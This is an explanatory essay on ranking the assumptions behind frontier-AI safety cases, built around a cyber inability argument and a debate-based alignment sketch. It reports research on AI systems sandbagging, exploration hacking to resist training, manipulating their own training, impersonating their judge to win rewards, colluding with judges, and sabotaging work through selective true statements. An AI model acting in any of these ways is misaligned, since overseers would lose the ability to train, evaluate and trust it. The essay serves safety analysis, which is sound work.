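# Whether empirical, conceptual and adversarial assumptions can share one ranking scale

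## What would it mean to rank a safety argument's assumptions?

A safety case is an argument, laid out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the practice's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The aerospace, car and health care industries have since adopted it. Researchers began adapting it in earnest to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, around 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which a developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, a reviewer checks it, and a board or a regulator decides. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

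A safety case has three main parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing, evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Broad claims split into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to bear on it.

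Every safety case also relies on assumptions, which are statements that it does not establish. Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram language that SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) defines, has a separate element for them. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a software manual, describes this element as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Whether a statement is an assumption depends on the argument, since one argument may assume what another tries to show.

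### A model too weak to be dangerous

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and argues that it is too weak to help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) lays out an argument of this type. Its main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Under that claim, it lists specific scenarios, such as the model raising a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators cannot safely stage that scenario, so they use capture-the-flag puzzles as proxy tasks, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. The model scores below the apprentice's level, and the developer concludes that it could not do the real task either, which supports the main claim.

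OpenAI used this kind of evidence in 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as good at hacking as they could make it. It still fell short of o3, another OpenAI model, which the company had already placed below the "High" level in its risk framework.

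The argument from weakness is becoming harder to make for the strongest models. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes that level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. The argument is still the simplest to break down into its assumptions, though, and it still applies to weaker models.

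A low score does not yield the conclusion by itself. The developer also needs several other things to be true:

- On capability, a model that fails the puzzles must also be unable to carry out the real attack. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that this requires success at the proxy to be necessary for success at the dangerous task. One unforeseen route around the proxy breaks the inference.
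- On training, further work by outsiders must not make the model much stronger. Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic general gains, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).
- On motives, attackers must bring no more skill and money than the tests allowed for. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically expert adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch. The model itself must also not have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.
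- On evaluator competence, the testers must be roughly as good as attackers at thinking up dangerous uses. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, who sort safety arguments into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference, ask for a testing team "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the AI systems.
- On concepts, the categories in the argument must leave no gaps. Goemans and colleagues split cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and then assume that the two together cover everything.

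### Three kinds of assumption

An empirical assumption is about something that observation or experiment could settle, such as what a model can do or how further training changes it. A conceptual assumption is about definitions, theory or mathematics, and its support comes mainly from reasoning or proof. An adversarial assumption is about the goals or future actions of an agent that may work against the safety measures, either a person or the AI system itself.

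This is a working classification, not a standard taxonomy. Lee and colleagues sort the claims, arguments and evidence in safety cases into their own families, which they describe as overlapping lenses rather than exclusive classes. The categories here overlap too. Judging whether a puzzle is a good proxy for an attack takes both experiment and analysis of what an attack consists of. Evaluator competence looks empirical, since one can count how many planted flaws a team finds, but an opponent sets the standard the team has to meet. A safety case that relies on two AI systems debating each other mixes the kinds of assumption even more.

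An assumption can change from empirical to adversarial while its wording stays the same. "The tests drew out everything the model can do" is an empirical assumption if the only worry is careless testing. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify it when the danger is human misuse, because evaluators can have deeper access to the model than the public gets. When the danger is the model acting on its own, the model might strategically underperform on the tests, and they find it unclear how anyone could justify the assumption.

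The conceptual group is no more uniform. Goemans and colleagues leave three of their completeness claims as assumptions without evidence. One is that every attack is either conventional or novel, which is true by logic, as they say, because the two are opposites. Another is that poor testing technique and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might understate a model's ability. This one could be false, because a technique that nobody has yet invented might draw out more ability, and it would be a stretch to call its absence poor technique. Both assumptions have the same standing in the diagram.

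### Four things a ranking could measure

A reviewer who asks for the weakest assumption in a case could be asking about plausibility (how likely an assumption is to be true) or about how much it claims. In logic, one statement is stronger than another if it entails the other but the other doesn't entail it. For example, "no attacker could make this model dangerous" is stronger than "no attacker with less than ten million dollars could make this model dangerous". The reviewer could also be asking about testability, or how far a feasible experiment could show the assumption to be wrong, or about the harm that follows if the assumption is false and everyone has relied on it.

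One fixed link connects the first two. If A entails B, every situation in which A is true is also one in which B is true, so the probability of A can be no higher than that of B:

P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A entails B.

No comparable link ties plausibility to testability, or either of them to harm. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) accordingly has assessors ask separately whether measurements support a claim, whether errors can be detected and reversed, and how severe the consequences are. Goemans and colleagues end by requesting two different rankings. They suggest putting a probability on each claim. They also want to know the relative importance of defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if upheld, and even an improbable defeater can matter more than all the others.

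Two assumptions from the cyber example show how far the rankings can diverge. The first, *no sandbagging*, is that the model did not hold back during the tests. The second, *right baseline*, is that the pass mark on the puzzles separates a non-expert from an apprentice.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues found the assumption of no sandbagging more plausible than the assumption about baselines. They thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception, but had definite doubts about baselines because volunteers in a study may not share the motives and constraints of real attackers. The baseline assumption is easier to test, though imperfectly, because evaluators can recruit apprentices and have them attempt the puzzles. A low score from the model could mean that it is weak or that it is pretending. Training the model on worked solutions helps to distinguish the two, though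 Goemans and colleagues list several ways this can fail. No sandbagging is also the more dangerous assumption to get wrong, because a model that hides its abilities makes every score unreliable, while a misplaced pass mark affects only one threshold and a cautious margin may absorb the error. Neither assumption is logically stronger, since either could be true without the other.

The 2024 judgement of plausibility is now dated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues only that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight, and it lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, calls the claim about covert capabilities the most important in the report's treatment of misalignment.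 Much of the rest treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence of good behaviour, which works only if the models could not have hidden misbehaviour. Yet the report is more confident about a different claim, calling it "very unlikely" that the models have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed.

An assumption may be testable in only one direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour an assessment uncovers is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Tests can therefore refute the claim that a model is weak far more easily than they can confirm it.

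### Scales, orders and missing units

Even after a reviewer settles on one meaning, a ranking can carry more or less information, depending on its scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order. Anthropic's grades "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" are ordinal, so the gaps between them are undefined. On an interval scale the gaps have meaning but the zero is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as probability, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. For example, Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety target of less than one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more, and a system at two in ten million would carry twice the permitted risk.

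The distinction matters when reviewers add or average grades, because sums and averages of ordinal grades depend on the numbers used as labels. Suppose reviewers grade two assumptions from 1 to 5 on plausibility and on testability, with 5 the best. The first gets 2 and 5, a sum of 7, and the second gets 4 and 4, a sum of 8, so the second ranks higher. If the grades are only ordinal, the reviewers could have labelled the top grade 9 instead of 5, because the order of the grades would be the same. The first assumption would then score 11 and the second still 8, which reverses the ranking even though the reviewers' judgments are the same.

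Orders also differ in whether they compare every pair of items. In a total order, one item in each pair ranks above the other or the two tie. A partial order can leave some pairs unranked, but the comparisons it does make must be consistent, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Entailment is a partial order. It places the claim about all attackers above the claim about attackers with less than ten million dollars, but it gives no order between the assumption that the model isn't sandbagging and the assumption that the baseline is right.

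Two things are incommensurable if they lack a common unit of measurement, and incomparable if neither ranks above the other and they are not equal. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. No obvious unit measures both the force of a logical truth and the force of a laboratory result. Yet the conceptual assumption that every attack is either conventional or novel is plainly more secure than the partly empirical, partly adversarial assumption that the evaluators' training methods matched those of the best-funded attacker.

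Incomparability is harder to establish, because it looks much like a tie. Philosophers tell the two apart by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose a reviewer cannot rank a well-argued theoretical assumption against a reasonably well-tested empirical one, and the empirical one then passes another test. If the two had been exactly equal, the empirical assumption should now rank as more secure. If the reviewer still cannot say which is more secure, they were not equal. They may still be comparable, because the reviewer may simply not know the answer. Much of the disagreement over a common scale is about whether, in such cases, a ranking exists that the reviewer doesn't know or there is no ranking at all.

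Ranking the assumptions behind a set of safety arguments requires one meaning of ranking, such as plausibility, that applies to empirical, conceptual and adversarial assumptions alike. Do the reasons for believing each assumption then support a total order, or do they order only some of the pairs? If there is a total order, do its distances or ratios mean anything? Assigning numbers proves little, because anyone can number the items on a finite list and sort them. Competent reviewers with the same evidence need to arrive at roughly the same numbers, on grounds they can state.

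Some decisions about safety arguments don't require ranking their assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart propose that development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability, and a regulator applying that rule only has to compare each assumption with a threshold. But a regulator choosing between arguments has to compare their assumptions with each other. One developer may argue that its model is too weak to do harm, based on tests and a guess about attackers' budgets. Another may concede that its model is dangerous and argue from a theorem that its oversight would catch any misuse. If the regulator can approve only one, or has the staff to audit only one closely, it needs to know which argument is weaker. If a guess about budgets can't be ranked against the premises of a theorem, there may be no fact about which argument that is.

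## How do the kinds of assumption differ within one safety argument?

Once a model can do serious damage, its developer has to argue that it won't, rather than that it is too weak to. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out such an argument for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They don't think anyone could make the argument convincingly with current techniques, and they wrote the sketch partly to find out what evidence is missing. The argument relies on mathematical theory, experiments and claims about what a deceptive system could do, so conceptual, empirical and adversarial assumptions all appear in one diagram.

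### Debate training

The system in the sketch is slightly better than people at AI research. One copy answers questions from staff and can't run code. A second copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a research question, it works for perhaps twelve hours, and it sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues discuss sabotage in more detail than any other danger. For example, the agent might send back a paper with faked data or false claims.

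People would struggle to check such papers well enough to reward the agent for the good ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to get round this problem. Alice, an AI player, gives an answer and breaks the case for it into subclaims. Bob, a second player, looks for weaknesses. They then break down one subclaim in the same way, and repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge. In the sketch, an AI model that simulates human verdicts judges that claim. The verdict decides the players' rewards, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever wins. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, training should make the players honest, which in the sketch means only that their answers are correct.

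Buhl and colleagues derive safety from four claims:

1. Training has brought the players close to a global equilibrium of the game, in which neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company uses the agent, because debate training continues on its real work.
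4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) said that theory should show that players in equilibrium are honest, and experiments should show that training has reached the equilibrium. The claim about honesty would then be conceptual and the claim about reaching equilibrium empirical, but the assumptions behind both claims are more mixed.

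### Reaching the equilibrium

Part of the claim about equilibrium requires a proof that there are good players who need only a realistic amount of computation. A developer can check the rest mostly by observing that the returns from training are shrinking and that the answers look sensible.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both sides of debates about mathematics problems. They then matched players from one stage of training against opponents from slightly earlier and later stages. For roughly the first 40% of training, later versions of one player, Alice, did better against a fixed version of the other, Bob. After that, neither player improved consistently, and they didn't seem to be cycling through the same strategies.

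Even so, the players may have settled into a local equilibrium, where no small change helps but a very different strategy would do better. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that training can find the global equilibrium. Their evidence is that efficient methods exist for much simpler games, whose strategies fit in a table.

An early test with small models went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used models of one to eight billion parameters and a version of the debate rules intended in the sketch. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% in the smallest model, and Alice's rewards were near zero or below at every size. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their evidence for this is thin, because the subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and players that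 can't break down an argument would fail under any rules.

Buhl and colleagues then assume that if training converges to the wrong solution, the most likely reason is that the model is deliberately holding back. They call this mostly a hunch and list no evidence for it. Training could also get stuck without any deception, and they have no good evidence against that. The assumption resembles the completeness claims in the cyber argument because both require that a list of dangers leaves out nothing important. It is mainly conceptual, and learning theory might one day support it.

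### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and training favours the better ones, so a good strategy that appears in none of the attempts can't be reinforced. Exploration hacking is when a model deliberately avoids certain strategies to influence how training changes it. In a debate, for example, Bob might know a strong counterargument but never use it, to keep humans from learning about it.

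The sketch was written with very little knowledge of how serious the problem was. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since built models that show this problem. They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, then used reinforcement learning to try to bring the knowledge back. A version taught to choose wrong answers recovered from 25%, the level of guessing, to over 50%. A version taught to choose the shortest answer didn't improve, even though it followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the other version.

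A third version passed about 65% of the tests on a set of coding tasks. When the code contained a line associated with safety evaluations, it passed only about 20%, and further reinforcement learning did not change that.

These models were easy to detect. A second AI model could identify them from their answers alone, and small random changes to their weights partly restored the hidden ability. Training on correct worked examples restored the biology score in ten steps. Jang and colleagues expected this, because the models had learned to underperform through narrow training and reasoned openly about doing so. Worked examples would also be scarce in the sketch's setting, where debate is meant to allow training on questions that people can't answer.

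The assumption that a model isn't holding back combines different kinds of assumption. Jang and colleagues list five requirements for exploration hacking: the model must recognise that it is in training, tend to think strategically about it, be able to devise a workable plan, act on that plan, and keep it up while training pushes the other way. Awareness, planning and persistence are capabilities, so a claim that the model lacks them is empirical. However, a model with a motive to hold back in training may also hold back when these capabilities are tested. The tendencies to think strategically and to act on a plan are closer to motives.

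Since all five are necessary, evidence that any one is missing would be enough. Leading models can already reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration if they know enough about their training. Jang and colleagues identify the bottleneck as the models' tendency to act on such reasoning. If this is right, the assumption now depends more on what models are inclined to do than on what they can work out.

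Buhl and colleagues try to avoid the question of inclination by asking for an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, whatever its reasons. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward doesn't fall much, she was probably playing as well as she could. This test is weaker if Bob is a copy of the same model and also holds back. Other ideas involve inspecting the model's weights. None of these ideas yet gives a robust guarantee, but the box for this evidence in the diagram is filled in, so the empty boxes understate how much is missing.

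A far more capable system might also manipulate training through gradient hacking, using knowledge of how updates change its weights to steer those updates, whereas exploration hacking only changes the data that the model learns from. Buhl and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that their system can't do this, because they have specified that it isn't extremely superhuman. This is an empirical assumption about capability, but it is supported by the description of the system, not by a test. It could also stop being true, since the agent keeps training while the company uses it.

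### Obfuscated arguments

Buhl and colleagues argue that equilibrium play is honest by comparing debate with an ideal computation that is too large to run. It would follow every argument and counterargument to the end and have a judge evaluate each end point. They assume that its answers would be mostly true, and that debate reaches nearly the same answers by following a single path.

The assumption that exhaustive debate finds the truth is conceptual and supported mainly by theoretical arguments. It could fail if a word changes meaning from one subclaim to another, so that each subclaim looks fine to a judge who sees it alone. Some truths may also be hard to establish through step-by-step argument, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project will work. Buhl and colleagues would use red-teaming, in which people try to break the argument, to show that they haven't overlooked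 other problems.

The best-known reason a single path might give a different answer is the obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither player can find in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both players know from a quick test that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these subclaims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number, so he usually challenges a true one and loses.

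In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives a probability for each subclaim and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks he is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. Her reward is larger the further off he is. Suppose one of a hundred subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob can give each a 99% chance of being true and still be certain that the whole argument fails. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't gain by challenging his estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over the questions, Bob can give estimates that Alice can't exploit, with computing effort comparable to hers.

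### Stability

But Bob can give the same estimates for a *true* argument with a hundred steps. He says that one step is wrong and that each has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. Alice can show that he is off by one percentage point on any step she picks, which earns her almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee that an honest Alice wins only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion.

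More exactly, suppose that each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being answered wrongly, with no restriction on how the errors go together. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(the conclusion comes out wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

An argument with a low ρ is robust. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the argument concludes that most studies do. To overturn that conclusion, an opponent has to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, or one-sixth of all the studies. If the opponent picks them at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4. In a proof with a hundred steps that must all hold, a single error in a randomly chosen step overturns the conclusion. Each step has a 1/100 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

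Buhl and colleagues weren't sure how to support the stability assumption, and its evidence box is the other one they leave empty. The definition of stability is conceptual, but whether questions in AI research have stable arguments is partly an empirical matter. Someone could investigate it by taking real research arguments apart and seeing how many subclaims have to fail before the conclusion does. Getting this assumption wrong is also less dangerous than the empty box suggests. Under prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice with an unstable argument may lose, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing from instability, so the company would have a less useful system but not a less safe one.

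The theory has changed since the sketch appeared. In their July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose that the main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error caused by how they had defined stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed it. Until then, a reviewer who treated the theorem as settled because it had a proof would have been relying on a mistake.

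*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the rules with simpler ones for the same class of problems. Bob now checks how sensitive Alice's argument is, and she loses at once if it is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. If Alice's original answer is false, a debate d levels deep has at least a 1/ρ^d probability of catching her. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that minimum is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of catching her. Checking every end point instead would take about 9.5 billion judgments if each claim had 99 subclaims.

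The new guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. It also requires a weaker assumption about training. Under the older rules, Bob had to learn a winning reply that could depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways, but now he can follow a fixed procedure that works against any Alice. The better theorem therefore reduces what a developer needs to show by experiment, although Alice still has to learn to answer correctly.

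Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol that can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers can't do substantially better than theirs on the same argument. Buhl and colleagues had hoped that better protocols might relax the need for stability. Within this framework, relaxing it would now require a further assumption about how human judgment works. The proof doesn't establish whether an AI research agent's questions have stable arguments, so it doesn't fill the empty box.

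### Human judges and the value of exploration

Theorems about debate assume that the final human verdicts are correct. The sketch needs only the weaker assumption that their systematic error is bounded, because random mistakes should average out over training. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish. They suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the experimenters know the answers. Good results there might not carry over to questions without known answers, where judges could share an unnoticed bias. It is also unclear how much error would be too much.

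The assumption about evaluator competence is partly adversarial because an AI judge stands in for the humans. The judge might deliberately misreport their judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues would try to show that the judge isn't capable of this, and they leave open whether such an argument would work for a capable judge.

Human and AI judges may also respond to debate differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the contrast in its title as its main finding. This is a reason for caution about using AI judges as stand-ins for human ones, though a weak model giving its own opinion isn't the same as a model simulating a person's.

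The experiments with AI judges are mildly encouraging. Kenton and colleagues trained a model using a weaker, frozen judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained tricks such as comments impersonating the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

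The critic needed a word limit, however, because without one it learned to win almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think that players will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped in coding and logic tasks only when the critic was also better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

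The value of evidence about exploration also depends on how reliable the judges are. Suppose a developer has a guarantee that the model has explored enough to find the strategies with the highest rewards. If the judges are sound, those strategies are the honest ones, but if the judges have a blind spot, they may be the ones that exploit it. The model that learned to impersonate its judge, for example, had explored quite successfully. Buhl and colleagues accept that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward is bad.

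The dependence also runs in the other direction, because trial debates test the judges only against arguments that the debaters choose to make. A debater that saves its most manipulative arguments for later makes the judges look more reliable than they are. So a reviewer can't assess the evidence for either assumption without also judging the other, which is awkward for any ranking that scores them one at a time.

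### Assuming the worst about motives

If everything so far holds, the agent still makes some errors. They could be harmless slips, or the agent could be deliberately making them where they do the most damage and the judges won't notice. Judging which is more likely would require a developer to guess the agent's motives. Buhl and colleagues instead treat every remaining error as the choice of a maximally skilled saboteur, and ask how many such actions it would need.

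Suppose that the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and errs in at most 0.1% of them, or about ten. If sabotage takes fifty bad actions, even a malicious agent will very probably fail. Experts in threat modelling would estimate the number needed. The company can raise that number by putting the final paper through many debates and using it only if it passes them all. The resets are meant to stop the agent from spreading a plan over several runs.

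The argument now rests on an assumption about what the agent could achieve instead of one about what it wants. It therefore works only where a few bad actions do little harm, which is why the sketch uses an isolated datacentre and leaves out questions involving value judgments. Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous systems probably won't work under such conditions. If a single action can cause a catastrophe, even a tiny error rate may be too high, and retraining afterwards comes too late. Good evidence that the agent is benign also doesn't strengthen the argument. Buhl and colleagues think human judges may be most likely to catch the worst errors, but the calculation doesn't account for this.

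The argument also depends on the model's motives through the error rate, because the 0.1% bound holds only if the model didn't hold back during training. Assuming the worst about the model wouldn't give a bound, since a maximally skilled saboteur would hold back undetected, so the developer still needs the exploration guarantee.

An agent that sabotaged a company's research by leaving things out might give no incorrect answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can pursue a hidden aim through its choice of which correct claims to present and how to frame them. They show mathematically, for another debate protocol, that a debater can shade its reports within the permitted margin and still win, while passing on an amount of hidden information that can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Buhl and colleagues recognise this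 danger and hope to reduce it by applying debate to the agent's individual actions as well as to the finished paper. The estimate of how many bad actions sabotage needs therefore depends on the conceptual assumption that counting incorrect answers captures the ways an agent can do harm.

| Assumption | Kind | Possible evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reaches an approximate global equilibrium | Empirical, with a conceptual part | Proof that efficient players exist; training curves; matches between players from different stages | A local equilibrium can look the same |
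| Holding back is the main reason training would settle in the wrong place | Mainly conceptual | Learning theory | Evidence box empty |
| The model doesn't hold back | Adversarial and empirical | Exploration guarantees; tests of the abilities it would need | No robust method yet |
| The system can't manipulate its own training | Empirical | Capability tests | Rests on the description of the system |
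| The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments | Conceptual | Proof | An honest player needs a stable argument |
| The ideal computation is stable | Conceptual and empirical | Proof; analysis of real research arguments | Evidence box empty |
| Human judgments have bounded systematic error | Evaluator competence, with an adversarial part | Trial debates; comparison with known answers; tests of the simulated judge | Unknown biases; no agreed limit on error |
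| The setting tolerates some errors | Empirical, with motives set to the worst case | Threat modelling; calculation from the error rate | Harm through correct but selective statements |

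## Why might a single probability scale be enough?

A reviewer can believe a claim more or less firmly whether it rests on a proof, a training curve or a threat model, even though these have no unit in common. On the subjective view of probability, which Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed between the 1920s and the 1950s, a common scale needs nothing more. A probability on this view is a credence, one person's degree of belief in a claim, and it shows in the risks the person would take on the claim being true. A credence isn't a frequency, so the claim doesn't have to belong to a long run of similar events. A person can have a credence about tomorrow's rain, an attacker's budget or an unproved theorem.

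### Betting against an urn

The reference lottery turns this idea into a measurement. Suppose a reviewer wants to rank three assumptions from the debate argument: an empirical one (the system can't manipulate its own training), an adversarial one (the model isn't holding back) and a conceptual one (an exhaustive debate would find the truth). For each assumption, she imagines an urn of 100 red and blue balls and chooses between two bets with the same $100 prize. One pays if the assumption is true, the other if she draws a red ball. She would rather bet on the assumption if five balls are red, and on the urn if 99 are. She adjusts the number of red balls until she doesn't mind which bet she gets. If she stops at 90 for the empirical assumption, 75 for the conceptual one and 60 for the adversarial one, she has ranked all three.

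Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, call the share of red balls at that point the matching probability. It equals her credence if she chooses by expected utility, that is, if she multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Write u for the value of the prize, A for the assumption and r for the share of red balls. She is indifferent when

P(A) × u = r × u, and therefore r = P(A).

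The size of the prize drops out. So does her dislike of risk, because both bets have the same two outcomes.

She compares each assumption only with an urn, so she never has to weigh a proof against a training curve. The urns are easy to compare with each other, since 90 red balls are better than 75. If her preferences are consistent, she must rank the assumption that matched 90 red balls above the one that matched 75, even if the evidence for the two can't be compared directly.

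Ramsey and de Finetti also argued that credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose the reviewer would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if an assumption is true, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents whether or not the assumption is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a person whose credences follow the rules would never accept one.

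Credences that obey the rules of probability let a reviewer combine assumptions of different kinds. The chance that at least one of several assumptions is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false, however they depend on each other. With credences of 90%, 75% and 60%, the sum is 10% + 25% + 40% = 75%, so the reviewer can conclude that all three hold with a probability of at least 25%. This bound is weak, but she couldn't derive it from a ranking without numbers.

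### When the reviewer has no answer

All of this depends on the reviewer being able to answer every question about the urn, a condition economists call completeness. Savage built it into his axioms, and the economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. Keynes had already argued that some probabilities can't be compared.

Someone might prefer to bet on the assumption when the urn has fewer than 60 red balls, prefer to bet on the urn when it has more than 85, and be unable to decide in between. If she were indifferent at 70, adding one more red ball would make her prefer the urn, but it doesn't. If her undecided range for this assumption overlaps with her range for another, the method may not rank the two. An interviewer can force her to pick a number for each, but a total order built from forced answers doesn't show that she had that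 order beforehand.

Forced answers can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose she is exactly 70% confident that a capability test is sound, but can place her confidence in a claim about the model's motives only somewhere between 50% and 95%. In a standard model of such choices, which Abdellaoui and colleagues use, the matching probability is a weighted average of the two ends:

matching probability = α × lower end + (1 − α) × upper end,

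where α is higher the more she dislikes unknown odds. At α = 0.5 the claim about motives comes out at 72.5%, above the capability test. At α = 0.8 it comes out at 59%, below it. Her beliefs are the same both times, and the order has reversed because of her taste for unknown odds.

Asking her to bet *against* the claim about motives as well detects some of these cases. At α = 0.8 she would match the bet for the claim at 59% and the bet against it at 14%, which add up to only 73%. At α = 0.5 the two numbers add up to exactly 100%, so the check doesn't reveal a problem.

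People often seem to have a range of probabilities for an event rather than a single number. Abdellaoui and colleagues replaced the ordinary urn with one whose contents are only partly known, which let them measure a person's range separately from any dislike of unknown odds. Their subjects bet on chips from a bag and on natural quantities such as the daily minimum temperature in Paris. The vast majority had ranges for the natural quantities, and the ranges narrowed when people had more information. A reviewer will hardly be more precise about the motives of a new model, since people give ranges even for the weather, which has decades of records behind it.

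A defender of the single scale can answer that Savage's axioms are advice about how to choose, and that people's failure to follow advice doesn't refute it. The regulator has to approve or reject the system, and either choice treats some assumptions as good enough to act on, which is a fair reason to want a number for every assumption. But approving one argument over another shows only that the regulator could choose. If a slightly different conversation would have reversed the choice, it is weak evidence of which argument is better supported.

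The urn has another weakness in safety work. The derivation assumed that the prize is worth the same whether or not the assumption is true, but $100 might be worth very little after a catastrophe. Suppose the reviewer is 80% sure that a system can't cause one, and the money would be worth half as much to her if it did. A bet on the assumption pays only in the good outcome, while the urn can pay in either. She would then need about 89 red balls before she preferred the urn. If the money would be worth nothing after a catastrophe, she would need 100, however much she doubted the assumption. So if the number of red balls is read as her probability, the method overstates confidence in the assumptions that are most dangerous to get wrong. Settling the bet before anyone uses the system would mostly fix this, if that is possible.

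### Theorems and omniscience

Conceptual assumptions raise a different problem, because standard probability theory leaves no room for doubt about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, it is a 7 in every possible situation, so every statement entails that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A claim can't be less probable than one that entails it, so a perfectly rational reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. The same goes for every theorem, however hard the proof. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

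Assuming logical omniscience makes the scale useless for ranking mathematical assumptions, because all the true ones get 100%, all the false ones get 0%, and the reviewer doesn't know which are which. For example, an earlier version of the debate theorem contained an error. An omniscient reasoner would have known this the day the preprint appeared, but everyone else needed a credence below 100% that reflected how often new proofs contain mistakes.

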